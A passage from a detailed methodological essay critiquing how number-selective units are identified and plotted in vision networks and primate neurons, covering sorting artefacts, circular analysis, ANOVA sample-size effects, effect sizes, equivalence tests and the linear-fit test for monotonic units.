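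The same sorting can mislead researchers about a network. In *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense*, Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022) built a two-layer network with random weights, 400 output units and inhibition between units in the same layer. They assigned each unit to the numerosity that produced its highest average response. They argued that the network does not use summation coding because the pooled curves peak at the preferred number instead of rising or falling throughout, but curves sorted this way have to peak there. The units' preferences were concentrated at the two ends of the 1-to-30 range, as one would expect if many of the units merely rise or fall.

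The rest of the curve's shape did depend on the network. When Zhou and colleagues removed the inhibition between input units, the curves fluctuated strongly, and the number response disappeared for images with a constant total dot area. Sorting cannot explain that difference, because they sorted the units the same way with and without the inhibition.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Nasr and colleagues pooled before rescaling, and Nieder and Merten did the reverse. The two orders can give quite different curves from the same data.

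If one unit responds to three numerosities with 0, 10 and 2, and another with 0, 1 and 0.9, both prefer the middle number. Pooling first gives averages of 0, 5.5 and 1.45, which rescale to 0, 1 and 0.26. Rescaling first gives 0, 1 and 0.2 for the first unit and 0, 1 and 0.9 for the second, which average to 0, 1 and 0.55. The results differ because pooling first gives more weight to the first unit, whose responses cover a range ten times as large, while rescaling first weights both units equally.

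This affects the measured width of a curve. Nieder and Merten computed their Weber fractions from the width of the fitted curve at half its height. In the example, the third numerosity lies below half height in one version and above it in the other, so the same two units would give a narrow curve in the first version and a wide one in the second.

Noise makes the difference larger. The sixteen values of a single rescaled noise unit have an expected average of exactly 0.5, because high and low deviations are equally likely. The peak is 1, so the other fifteen values average 7/15, or 0.47. Pooling such curves gives a spike on a plateau at 0.47, however many units there are. If the curves are pooled first, the errors cancel before the rescaling and the floor lies near 0. Noise therefore tends to raise the tails of the neural curves more than those of the network curves. Any comparison of their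 heights or widths should use curves processed in the same order.

### What rescaling and averaging hide

Min–max normalisation removes a unit's baseline and its modulation depth, which is how much its response changes relative to its overall level. A unit that responds with 100, 101 and 100.2 has the same rescaled curve as one that responds with 0, 10 and 2, even though the first unit's response changes by only 1 percent. A later stage of processing could read the second unit easily, but could use the first only if there were very little noise.

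This may be partly why rescaled curves look similar in networks that differ in other ways. Zhang and Wu applied the 2019 procedure to untrained networks with two kinds of random starting weights, and both kinds gave peaked curves resembling the monkeys'. But Cho and colleagues found much sharper tuning in the selective units of a trained AlexNet than in those of an untrained one.

Averaging tuning curves hides their individual shapes. The two invented units below both prefer ten items, and each has a second, smaller peak at one end of the range.

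| | 2 items | 6 items | 10 items | 14 items | 18 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 5 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Unit B | 1 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The average has a single peak and falls smoothly on both sides, but neither unit's curve does. The ANOVA does not exclude units with two peaks, because it tests only whether the averages differ.

Even monotonic units can combine into a smooth pooled curve that peaks in the middle of the range if their responses level off. Suppose one unit's response rises up to ten items and then stays level, while another's stays level up to ten and then falls. A slight error can make both units' average responses highest at ten. The rising unit then forms the left slope of the pooled curve and the falling unit the right slope. This mixture avoids the reversed flank that a single falling response leaves, so such a curve does not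 prove that the units in it are individually tuned. Checking that requires looking at the curves of single units, either all of them or a random sample.

### How the number of units changes the curve

The sixteen pooled curves in the 2019 study average very different numbers of units. The curve for one item is an average of 1,110 units, while the curve for 22 items is an average of only 19. The four curves for 18, 20, 22 and 24 items include 89 units in total, or 2.5 percent of all the selective units. Yet each curve counts as one point in the analysis of how width grows with preferred numerosity.

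Pooling more units gives a smoother curve and, under min–max normalisation, a lower one away from the peak. Normalisation sets the lowest point of the pooled curve to zero. With few units, that point is likely to be unusually low by chance, which raises the other points after normalisation. For pure noise, with one unit's standard error again set to 1, the approximate figures are as follows.

| Units pooled before rescaling | Chance scatter of each point away from the peak | Average height of those points after rescaling |
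|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 19 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 1,110 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Real number-dependent responses would reduce the effect but not reverse it. Numbers preferred by few units get rougher curves with higher tails, and in this network those are large numbers. Part of the increase in tuning width with preferred number could therefore come from the smaller groups of units. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the groups preferring 28 and 30 are larger again (81 and 133 units), and the overall correlation between width and number was still 0.96.

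Units that passed the ANOVA by chance also affect small groups more. If no unit depended on number, about 370 would still pass, and their preferences would be spread evenly, with about 23 units at each numerosity. The groups preferring 18 to 24 items contain 25, 24, 19 and 21 units. There should be fewer chance passes in reality, since many units do respond to number or to the stimulus set, but the size of these four groups is not evidence that the network has units tuned to those numbers. Chance passes hardly matter for the group preferring one item, where they would account for about 23 of the 1,110 units.

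### What the error bars measure

The error bars on the published network curves show the standard error across units, which is the standard deviation of the units' responses divided by the square root of the number of units. It estimates how much the average would change if one independently drew another set of similar units, and with 1,110 units it is tiny.

Error bars do not show whether a peak comes from sorting. Pooling 1,110 noise units whose highest values all fell at the same number gives a peak 1.88 above the rest of the curve. The error bars are about 0.02 on the peak and 0.03 elsewhere, so the peak looks overwhelmingly significant even though sorting produced it.

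The units are not independent, either. All of them respond to the same 21 images of each numerosity, so if those images have unusually many dots near the centre, many units will deviate in the same direction. Units in the same feature map also share their weights. Since the final layer has only 768 maps, at least 342 of the 1,110 units preferring one item must repeat a filter that another unit in the group applies at a different position in the image.

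Pseudoreplication is the error of treating related observations as independent. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) examined the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, found the error in 12 percent of them, and suspected it in another 36 percent that gave too little information to decide.

The size of the problem follows from a standard formula. If N values have a standard deviation s and any two of them have a correlation r, the standard error of their average is

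s · √((1 + (N − 1) · r) / N)

With r = 0, the standard error for 1,110 units is 0.03 s. With r = 0.1, it is 0.32 s, more than ten times as large, and the standard error for 19 units is 0.38 s. The curve for one item would then be only slightly more reliable than the curve for 22 items, despite having 58 times as many units.

Error bars across units also don't measure how much the curve would change in another network with different starting weights. Nasr and Nieder addressed this for untrained networks by averaging over 100 repetitions, each with new random weights and new images. A claim about networks of this kind, rather than about one network and one set of images, requires measuring the variation between such repetitions.

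### Circular analysis

The problem with the peak is an example of what neuroscientists call circular analysis. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines an analysis as circular if its assumptions distort its results. The usual cause is "double dipping", or using the same data to select something and then to measure it. The paper includes sorting in its definition and gives the sorting of neurons by their tuning as an example.

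They demonstrated the effect with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select the small volumes of brain tissue that differed between conditions. They then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the object's category and the person's task with more than 90 percent accuracy, and it did equally well on random numbers.

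The split into halves came too late, because the test data had already been used to select the volumes. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the volumes from the training half only, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object category stayed at about 75 percent. The circular analysis had exaggerated the real category effect and produced a false task effect, and its output did not show which of the two was real.

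A strict significance test at the selection stage does not solve the problem. In one simulation, a brain region had equal activity in conditions A and B and none in C and D, and was located with a properly corrected test of A against D. Activity in the selected region then seemed higher in A than in B, and the difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, where a valid test would give about five. The region was active, but chance deviations in favour of A had helped to determine its edges. Similarly, the ANOVA in the number studies can show that a unit's responses vary with number, but it does not make the height or position of the peak trustworthy.

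Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 42 percent of 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, since some distortions are small and some papers do not rely on the affected result.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the same mistake in studies that sort neurons by their activity before a treatment. Neurons with low initial activity then seem to increase their firing even if the treatment does nothing, because some were low only by chance and return to their usual level at the next measurement. Similarly, a unit's response to its "preferred" number may be high partly by chance, so it is likely to be lower on the next set of images.

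### Plotting held-out data

Choosing the preferred numerosity on one half of the images and plotting the responses to the other half avoids this problem. The ANOVA must also use only the first half, or the selection will bias the plot, as it did in the brain-scan example. Testing a network doesn't require splitting a small set, since a computer can easily generate thousands of new dot images.

In the invented examples, noise units that peaked at ten in the first half have the same expected response to every number in the second, so the peak disappears. The falling units that had seemed to prefer two or four go back to 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12, with the highest response to one item. A unit truly tuned to four would still peak at four, but the peak would usually be lower. The size of that drop is an estimate of how much of the original peak was due to chance.

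Min–max normalising the held-out curve with its own minimum and maximum stretches even a nearly flat curve to full height, so plotting only the result is misleading. It is better to keep the original response values, or to rescale with the minimum and maximum from the first half. After that rescaling, the held-out curve can peak well below 1, which shows that its peak response was weaker than the first half's.

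When data are scarce, researchers can swap the roles of the two halves and average the two held-out curves. This simple form of cross-validation uses all the data for plotting, provided that researchers redo the selection from scratch each time. Even with held-out data, the average of the two-peaked units above would still look single-peaked, although each unit would keep both its peaks on new images.

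Network researchers already use held-out data for other purposes. *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* splits the trials into halves to measure how many dimensions the population's activity has, but its tuning curves average all the responses. Cho and colleagues use held-out data to measure how much a network's responses to different quantities overlap.

Another safeguard is to compare the curves with those from a model that has no tuned units. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) recommends such benchmark models for a related circularity, in which researchers present known facts as new discoveries. For number tuning, the benchmark could be a population of units whose responses rise or fall with number, with realistic noise, put through the same ANOVA, sorting and rescaling. If the benchmark also produces a feature of the real curves,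 that feature is not evidence of tuning.

### How far the neural curves are affected

Nieder and Merten, like Viswanathan and Nieder, chose each neuron's preferred numerosity from the same trials they used to draw its curve. This guarantees that the pooled curves have peaks and makes those peaks somewhat too high. Pure noise is a minor problem in these data, because many more neurons passed the ANOVA than chance would explain. Viswanathan and Nieder could have drawn pooled curves from their shuffled data to show how much of the peaks came from sorting neurons by preferred numerosity.

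Errors in assigning neurons to groups are a greater concern, and Nieder and Merten have better evidence on this than the network study. The preferences measured in the two halves of their data had a correlation of 0.80, which would have been near zero if the preferences had been mostly noise. The 0.80 is probably a little too high, because the neurons had already passed an ANOVA on all the trials, which favours neurons whose two halves of data agree by chance.

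A high correlation also doesn't require peaks in the middle of the range. Suppose half the neurons respond less as number increases, and their preferred number switches between 1 and 2 across the two halves of the trials, while the rest respond more and switch between 28 and 30. The correlation would be close to 1. Nieder and Merten found neurons preferring every number they tested, so this extreme case does not describe their data, but the correlation alone cannot show how stable the preferences for 12 or 16 are. Judging that stability would require each group's held-out curve, and with 150 neurons spread over sixteen groups, many of those curves would be rough.

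Sorting may also exaggerate the link between tuning and mistakes. In both the monkeys and the network, the response to the preferred numerosity was weaker on error trials. If the preferred numerosity is chosen mainly from correct trials, the response to it on those trials is probably inflated by the chance variation that helped make it the highest. Error trials play little part in the choice and lack this inflation, so the response would be somewhat weaker on them even if tuning had no bearing on mistakes. It would be fairer to choose the preferred numerosity from half of the correct trials and compare the error trials with the other half.

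## How the number of test images changes which units count as selective

The 2019 study used seven images per cell. When Zhang and Wu tested a network with more images per cell, fewer units passed the selection test, and with enough images none did. They concluded that the study's number-selective units were an artefact of its small sample. Their measurements are a serious problem for the 2019 claim, but chance does not explain those measurements well.

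### More images, fewer selective units

Zhang and Wu repeated the ANOVA on an object-recognition network of the 2019 design, with between 5 and 100 images per cell. About 2 percent of the units passed with 20 images, compared with 9.6 percent in the original study, and none passed with 80. They also tested an untrained network with the same design and weights drawn at random from −0.1 to 0.1. With seven images per cell, 12.8 percent of its units passed, more than in the trained network, but this share also fell rapidly as they added images.

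Zhang and Wu write that too few units remain at the larger sample sizes to form the pooled curves. They also note that the object-recognition network's units preferring 1, 2 and 4 still respond distinctly to those numbers, and they call for further research on this.

The ANOVA tests each unit separately, so a unit that responds at random has the same chance of passing in a network of a hundred units as in one of a million. More units pass by chance in a larger network, but they make up the same share of the total. The gap between 336 test images and 37,632 units therefore explains less of the 2019 result than has been suggested.

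The untrained network is a better argument against the 2019 conclusion. It shows that a network can have the selected units without learning to recognise objects, whatever those units respond to.

### A network trained on number

Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to identify the number of dots in an image. Its sixteen possible answers were the numerosities used in the monkey experiments. They trained it on 9,600 dot images, 200 per cell, and it answered correctly for 95.6 percent of new images of the same kind. 68.4 percent of its units counted as selective in the ANOVA, and about 60 percent still did with 100 images per cell.

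Units can therefore satisfy the selection rule even with a large sample. Unlike the object-recognition network, this network had been trained to give the same answer for ten dots whichever stimulus set they came from, which probably removed most of its units' sensitivity to the set.

The number-trained network did much worse on slightly different images. When Zhang and Wu increased the variation in dot size by 50 percent, accuracy fell to 64.2 percent. In a similar test in their supplement, with 50 percent more variation in density, accuracy fell to 55.8 percent. Most of the errors were on images with larger numbers of dots. In the density test, the network was right on 91.3 percent of images with one dot, 85.3 percent with four and 28.3 percent with thirty.

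With the more varied dot sizes, the share of selective units fell steadily as the number of images grew and reached zero at 100 images per cell.

### What the reviewers thought

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Zhang and Wu's paper, published the paper's four reviews. All four reviewers accepted the critique of the 2019 study. One thought it "imperative to publish" because the 2019 study had appeared in a prominent journal and other researchers were already citing it. That reviewer also wondered how confident one can be that biological neurons' tuning curves are relevant to number, given that random networks have similar ones.

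The reviewers were less impressed by the number-trained network. Zhang and Wu had argued that it could subitize, or tell at a glance how many items are in a small group. One reviewer called this conclusion "overreaching in a similar fashion" to the 2019 study, because the network had failed when dot size changed modestly. Another wanted tests with radically different images.

The meta-reviewer recommended accepting Zhang and Wu because of its critique, but asked for a weaker claim about subitizing. The claim in the published abstract is accordingly only that such networks cope better with changed images when the numbers are small. The supplement still contains the claim that the network "passed the generalization tests on subitizing".

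The reviewer who wanted the critique published also asked for effect sizes, a correction for the large number of tests, and a simple classifier trained to read the number from the activity of the whole layer. This reviewer wrote that without a correction, 1 percent of the selected units are probably false positives. That figure understates the problem, because up to about 370 of the 3,601 units selected in 2019, or one in ten, could have passed by chance.

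The reason units stop passing the selection rule when the experimenter adds images depends on which part of the rule they fail. None of the four reviews of Zhang and Wu discusses this.

### Whether the selected units were chance findings

For a unit that responds at random, with a threshold of 0.01 for each of the rule's three tests, the probability of passing is approximately

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098

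or 0.98 percent. The number of images does not appear in this calculation, because the ANOVA adjusts its critical values to the sample size. A network consisting entirely of such units would therefore have about 370 selective units at any sample size.

The measurements do not fit this prediction. With seven images per cell, nearly ten times as many units passed as predicted. With eighty images per cell, none passed, although chance should have produced hundreds if most units were noise. So nearly all the units must respond consistently to something in the images.

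Adding images cannot make it harder for a unit to show a significant effect of number. A real effect becomes easier to detect, and a unit without one keeps its 1 percent chance of passing. The units that drop out must therefore do so because the effect of stimulus set or the interaction has become significant. A unit counts as selective only if neither is significant, and more images make these effects easier to detect too.

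### How small effects exclude units

Cohen's f is a standard measure of the size of such an effect. It is the standard deviation of the true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses around those averages. Suppose a unit's average responses in the three stimulus sets are 18.8, 20 and 21.2, and its responses to images with the same number and stimulus set have a standard deviation of 10. Then f is about 0.1, conventionally a small effect. The stimulus set would account for about 1 percent of the unit's variation, leaving aside the variation due to number.

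With seven images per cell, the ANOVA detects a stimulus-set effect of this size in about 16 percent of cases. This rises to 59 percent with 20 images and over 99 percent with 80. The ANOVA detects an interaction of the same size less often, in about 3, 12 and 89 percent of cases respectively, because the test spreads it over 30 independent comparisons, (16 − 1) × (3 − 1).

The table shows how often four invented units would pass the whole rule, if their responses meet the assumptions of the ANOVA.

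| Invented unit | 7 images per cell | 20 images | 80 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds at random | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Depends strongly on number (f = 0.4) and on nothing else | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Depends strongly on number (f = 0.4) and slightly on stimulus set (f = 0.1) | 83% | 41% | under 1% |
| Depends on number in one stimulus set only (f = 0.2 for number, 0.28 for the interaction) | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |

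The unit with a slight dependence on stimulus set responds to number in the same way however many images are used. It usually counts as selective with seven images per cell but almost never with eighty, because the larger sample makes its dependence on stimulus set detectable. If every selective unit in the 2019 network had a stimulus-set effect of about f = 0.13, that effect alone would reduce the selective share from 9.6 percent to about 2 percent at 20 images per cell.

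The unit in the last row is the kind that the control sets should exclude. It might respond to dot size and seem to respond to number only where size and number vary together. With seven images per cell, the test for an interaction is too weak to exclude all such units. If most of the network's units were like this, more than a tenth of them could count as number-selective with seven images per cell and almost none with twenty, even though none of them responds to number itself.

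Larger samples exclude both kinds of unit, so the falling share of selective units does not show which kind made up the original 3,601. Zhang and Wu showed that the 2019 sample was too small to establish that the selected units ignore the appearance of the dots, which is what Nasr and colleagues meant by "abstract numerosity". But although no units passed at 80 images per cell, this does not show that they carry no information about number, because at that sample size the rule has a 50% chance of rejecting a unit for a stimulus-set effect that accounts for 0.2% of its variation.

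### Accurate answers without selective units

The number-trained network of Zhang and Wu is direct evidence that units can carry information about number and still fail the rule. In the test with more varied dot sizes, none of its units passed at 100 images per cell, yet the network gave the right number for 64.2 percent of the images, compared with the 6.25 percent expected from guessing among sixteen answers. The network computes its answer only from the outputs of the last feature layer, averaged within each feature map, so that layer must carry a good deal of information about number.

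This could happen in two ways. Single units may respond strongly to number but also to dot size, which disqualifies them as number-selective. Or each unit may respond only weakly to number, while the average over the 49 units of a feature map gives a clearer signal. In either case, counting number-selective units is a poor way to measure what a layer represents.

Cho and colleagues have since trained the classifier that the NeurIPS reviewer asked for, using AlexNet, and it addresses this more directly. They showed the network 18,000 images of black and white dots, controlling for dot size, total area and spatial extent. The classifier learned to read the total number of dots, from 1 to 30, from all 43,264 outputs of the last convolutional layer. On new images, the classifier found the exact number 29.2 percent of the time when the network had been trained on photographs and 21.4 percent when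 the network was untrained. Random guessing would give about 3 percent. The images also varied in the proportion of white dots, so the classifier could not rely on one fixed pattern for each number. Cho and colleagues still used the 0.01 rule to select single units, without correcting for the number of tests.

### Limits of the false-positive calculation

The figure of 0.98 percent depends on the ANOVA's assumptions, including that responses have the same spread in every cell, which network outputs often violate. In an extreme case, where a unit has the same true average response to all sixteen numerosities but its responses vary between images for only one of them, the test finds a significant effect of number about 15 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Real units are unlikely to be this extreme, because they cannot give negative outputs, so a larger spread usually comes with a larger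 average. Some of the 9.6 percent could still be false positives of this kind, but they cannot explain the fall, because the error rate stays at about 15 percent with 80 images per cell.

The outputs are also far from normally distributed, since the network replaces negative values with zero and some units may output zero for most images. This matters most in small samples, so the false-positive rate with seven images per cell is less certain than the rate with eighty.

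The units are also not independent, because they share weights and images. This doesn't change the share of units expected to pass by chance, but it makes the actual share vary more between sets of images. If the 37,632 units were independent noise, typically between about 350 and 390 would pass. If all the units in a map passed or failed together, there would be only 768 independent results, and the share passing would typically be between 0.6 and 1.3 percent. That is still far below 9.6 percent, but units in different maps can also be correlated, which would widen the range.

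Repeating the test with new images and new networks can rule out a fluke. Nasr and Nieder found that 16.91 percent of units in untrained networks were selective, averaged over a hundred such repetitions. Correlations between units cannot raise such an average from 1 percent to nearly 17 percent.

### The same rule applied to noisy neurons

Nasr and colleagues matched their sample sizes to those of the monkey experiments, but this did not make the two tests equally strict, because trial-to-trial noise in neurons hides small effects of the stimulus set.

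Suppose a neuron fires an average of 9.5, 10 and 10.5 spikes in the three stimulus sets, and differences between images in the same cell of the design add a standard deviation of one spike. Without trial noise, the effect size f would be about 0.41, and a test with seven images per cell would detect the effect almost every time. With the trial noise that Qi and Constantinidis measured in untrained monkeys, the total standard deviation is about 3.9 spikes and f drops to 0.10, so the test would detect the effect only about 18 percent of the time. The neuron would therefore usually meet the requirement of no significant effect of stimulus set, while a network unit with the same dependence on stimulus set, which has no trial noise, would usually fail it.

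Noise also hides effects of number, which makes that part of the rule harder to pass. Noise therefore favours neurons that respond strongly to number and only moderately to anything else. In a neuron, "no significant effect of stimulus set" often means that any effect was too small to detect above the noise, whereas in a network unit tested with 80 images per cell it means that there is almost no effect.

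Neuronal studies can use very small samples. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (Ditz and Nieder, 2020) applied the rule, with the same 0.01 threshold, to crow neurons with as few as three correct trials per condition. With so few trials, only a large effect of the control images could disqualify a neuron.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, had more data, with an average of 46 correct trials per condition. They recorded from a visual area of the pigeon brain during a number-matching task. Of 467 neurons, 191 (41 percent) passed a similar rule, which required an effect of number, without an effect of stimulus type or an interaction, in at least eleven consecutive 200-millisecond windows. Almost no network units pass with about 46 observations per condition,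 but the two tests are very different. A neuron firing at 10 spikes per second produces only two spikes in a 200-millisecond window, so the noise is large. Each session also included only one kind of control image, so a neuron had to be insensitive to only one of density, total area and total perimeter.

Each session used 60 images, or six per condition if the experimenters divided them evenly, so each image appeared many times. The additional trials repeated these images and therefore reduced only the trial noise.

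Wu and colleagues warn that percentages of selective neurons from different studies "should be compared cautiously", because they depend on the task, the stimuli and the selection criteria. The same applies to comparing the 9.6 percent of network units that were selective with the roughly 10 percent of neurons in untrained monkeys. With 20 images per cell, only about 2 percent of the network's units would have counted as selective, and a longer recording could change the monkeys' percentage too.

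### The study of zero

Nasr and Nieder's 2021 paper found that 10.47 percent of units were selective with 40 images per cell. In Zhang and Wu's tests, the share had already fallen to about 2 percent at 20 images per cell. Despite this apparent contradiction, three features of the 2021 paper's design prevent it from answering the critique, which it does not cite.

With five numbers, 40 images per cell gives a total of 600 images, less than twice the 336 in the 2019 study. Sensitivity to a stimulus-set effect depends on this total. An effect of f = 0.1 would reach significance about 34 percent of the time with 600 images, compared with 93 percent in a sixteen-number design with 40 images per cell. The five-number design would detect an interaction of the same size about 16 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the 2019 study.

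A blank display is always the same image, so Nasr and Nieder added noise to vary the responses. They multiplied the output of every convolutional unit by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Object recognition accuracy fell only slightly, from 49.9 to 48.6 percent. But the noise can hide small effects of stimulus set, just as trial noise does in a neuron, so it may have helped more units count as selective.

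The blank displays also change what the test measures. A unit that responds equally to one, two, three and four dots but differently to none still shows a significant effect of number. A fifth of the selective units preferred zero, and the 10.47 percent figure does not show how many units would have passed if tested only on displays with dots.

Nasr and Nieder then repeated the test with numbers from 0 to 30, and 3,496 units (9.3 percent) passed. This test is closer to the conditions of the critique, but they do not report how many images per cell they used. It again included blank displays, so it presumably needed the added noise too.

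The two groups agree that untrained networks have more selective units than trained ones, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Zhang and Wu consider it an "absurd conclusion" that a random network contains number detectors, and they fault the method that leads to it. Nasr and Nieder take the finding as a sign that sensitivity to number is inherent in layered image processing and matures with training on objects. Both interpretations assume that passing the rule means something definite about a unit, either that it detects number or that it is a false positive.

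The groups could settle the factual part of the disagreement by testing the trained network on the original sixteen numerosities, without added noise, at 7, 40 and 80 images per cell. They would report separately how many units fail the rule because of number, stimulus set and interaction. If the calculations above are right, using more images will increase the share of units with a significant effect of number but reduce the share that pass the whole rule.

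### Effect sizes and equivalence tests

Whether an effect is significant depends on both its size and the number of images. Reporting the effect's size directly avoids confusing the two. The NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wu suggested eta squared (η²), the share of a unit's total variation that a factor accounts for. If a unit's responses have a total variation of 1,000, measured as the sum of squared deviations from the overall average, and differences between the numerosities account for 300 of this, η² is 0.3.

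In small samples η² is too high, because chance differences between averages also count as explained variation. For a unit that responds at random, the expected η² for sixteen numerosities is 15/335, or 4.5 percent, with 336 images, and 0.4 percent with 3,840. A related measure, omega squared, corrects for this by subtracting the amount expected from chance:

ω² = (SS − df · MSE) / (SST + MSE)

where SS is the variation explained by the factor, df is the number of independent comparisons (15 for sixteen numerosities), MSE is the average squared variation within cells, and SST is the total variation. Wu and colleagues calculated ω² for number, stimulus type and their interaction at each moment of the pigeons' response. In a network, the distribution of the three values across all units would show whether most of them resemble the invented unit with a trivial dependence on stimulus set or the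 one that responds to number in a single set.

A selection rule also needs a way to establish that an effect is negligible, because a non-significant result does not show this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as some margin, rather than that there is no effect, and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) describes such a test for η² in an ANOVA and calls it a non-inferiority test. The researcher chooses a margin Δ and tests whether the data rule out that group membership explains more than Δ of the variation.

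With an equivalence test for the stimulus sets, using a margin of 1 percent and a 0.05 threshold, units with little or no stimulus-set effect would pass more often as the number of images increased. A unit with no effect would pass only about 22 percent of the time with seven images per cell, because so few images cannot rule out a small effect. It would pass about 76 percent of the time with 20 images and almost always with 80. A unit whose stimulus-set effect explains 0.2 percent of its variation fails the current requirement about half the time with 80 images per cell, but would pass the equivalence test about 96 percent of the time.

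The researcher has to justify the margin, preferably before looking at the data. A fixed margin of 1 percent is strict for a unit in which number explains 40 percent of the variation and lenient for one in which it explains 2 percent, so it may be better to set the margin in proportion to the unit's number effect. The interaction needs its own equivalence test because it shows whether a tuning curve changes shape between stimulus sets.

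Trial noise lowers both η² and ω² in neurons, so using effect sizes is not enough to make neurons and network units comparable. A physiologist could correct for this by showing each of many different images several times, estimating the trial noise from the repetitions, and subtracting it from the total variance.

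## Peaked or monotonic: how the sorting rule decides

A unit that peaks at, say, ten dots can pass the ANOVA, and so can a monotonic unit that responds less with every added dot. Sorting then assigns both a preferred numerosity. Researchers need a further rule to separate peaked units from monotonic ones, and the number of each they find depends heavily on the rule they choose.

### Two ways to represent number

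A monotonic unit represents number by how strongly it responds, while a group of peaked units represents it by which of them respond most. A network can choose the larger of two groups of dots by comparing a rising unit's response to each. Recognising exactly ten dots is harder with monotonic units, because no weighted sum of units that rise or fall in a straight line is highest at ten. Peaked units make this easy, and they also tolerate changes in overall activity. If every response to ten dots drops by a fifth, a rising unit's output matches that for a smaller number, but the units preferring ten still respond most.

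Some models of number coding compute peaked responses from an earlier stage of monotonic units, while others have only monotonic units. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, describe a simulation by Hope and colleagues in which 200 artificial agents foraged on a grid whose cells held from zero to nine pieces of food. Each agent had a small neural network, and the agents that collected food fastest were more likely to pass on their connection weights. After several million rounds, many agents could pick the larger of two food sources, and the activity of units in their networks rose or fell steadily with the amount of food. The agents never had to recognise a particular number, so they had no obvious need for peaked units.

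Brains show both peaked and monotonic responses. Zhang and colleagues found with functional MRI that the signal in early visual areas rises with the number of dots shown. The signal follows the logarithm of the image's aggregate Fourier power slightly more closely than the logarithm of the number of dots. Aggregate Fourier power is the combined strength of the coarse and fine stripe patterns that add up to the image, and it depends little on the size or spacing of the dots. Because the signal pools many neurons, it does not show that single neurons in these areas are monotonic. But other researchers have recorded single neurons with monotonic responses in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area, another part of the parietal lobe.

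Nasr and colleagues point instead to recordings from humans, monkeys and crows in which, they write, "exclusively tuned number neurons were reported". The ANOVA rule used in the monkey recordings cannot show that the neurons were exclusively tuned, because it does not separate monotonic neurons from tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that a neuron whose response rises with number is hard to distinguish from one tuned to the largest number tested, and a neuron whose response falls is hard to distinguish from one tuned to the smallest.

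### Earlier networks with monotonic units

The best-known network model of number before 2019 produced monotonic units. In 2012 Stoianov and Zorzi trained a generative network, which learns to reconstruct its input instead of labeling it, on 51,200 black-and-white images of up to 32 objects. According to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, some units came to represent number monotonically and others size. The network got its number signal by adding up the outputs of many small spatial filters and correcting for the objects' total area. A simple classifier using these units' outputs could judge which image had more objects about as well as human adults.

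Zorzi and Testolin later tested a similar network before it had learned anything about sets of objects. Its first layer contained fixed detectors for light and dark spots, of a kind that seems to develop in animals without visual experience, and its second layer had random weights. A classifier trained on the second layer's outputs compared numbers with a Weber fraction of about 0.35, which fell to 0.20 as the network learned from images. They found both monotonic and peaked units in the model, so even this line of work does not support a purely monotonic code.

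### A straight line as the test for monotonic units

Nasr and colleagues called a unit monotonic if it passed the ANOVA rule, its preferred numerosity was 1 or 30, and a straight line fit its tuning curve with an r² above 0.5. They counted all other selective units as tuned. In the last layer, 9.6 percent of units were selective, but only 0.5 percent were monotonic by this rule. They concluded that monotonic units are "not relevant for the number sense".

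The r² of a straight-line fit measures how much of the variation in a curve the line accounts for:

r² = Sxy² / (Sxx · Syy)

Here Sxx is the sum of the squared deviations of the numerosities from their mean, Syy is the same sum for the responses, and Sxy is the sum of the products of the two deviations. An r² of 1 means the points lie exactly on a line. A curve that never stops falling can still have a low r² if it bends sharply.

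Suppose a unit's response is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of dots. If it responds with 60 to one dot, it responds with 30 to two dots, 15 to four, 6 to ten and 2 to thirty. With the response to one dot set to 1, the sixteen numerosities in the 2019 study give

r² = 24.05² / (1330.9 × 0.953) ≈ 0.46

This unit's response never rises as the number increases, but the unit counts as tuned to the number one because 0.46 is below the cutoff. The table gives the same calculation for other falling responses, using both linear and logarithmic numerosity axes.

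| Response that falls with n | r² on a linear axis | r² on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| With the logarithm of n | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| As 1/√n | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| As 1/n | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| As 1/n² | 0.27 | 0.60 |

On a logarithmic axis, all five would count as monotonic. The 2019 paper does not name the axis used for the straight-line fit, but the wording suggests it was linear. That choice is hard to reconcile with the authors' argument that the network represents number on a compressed scale. If so, a monotonic unit's tuning curve should be straight on the compressed axis and curved on the linear one.

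Errors in the measured averages lower r² further. The r² of a response that falls with the logarithm of n would drop below the cutoff if the error variance reached about two-thirds of the variance of the true averages.

The straight-line condition keeps most units that respond most strongly at an end of the range from counting as monotonic. Of the 3,601 selective units, 1,110 preferred one item and 133 preferred thirty, a total of 1,243, or 35 percent. About 188 of these, 0.5 percent of the layer, counted as monotonic. The responses of the other 1,055 or so did not fit a straight line well enough.

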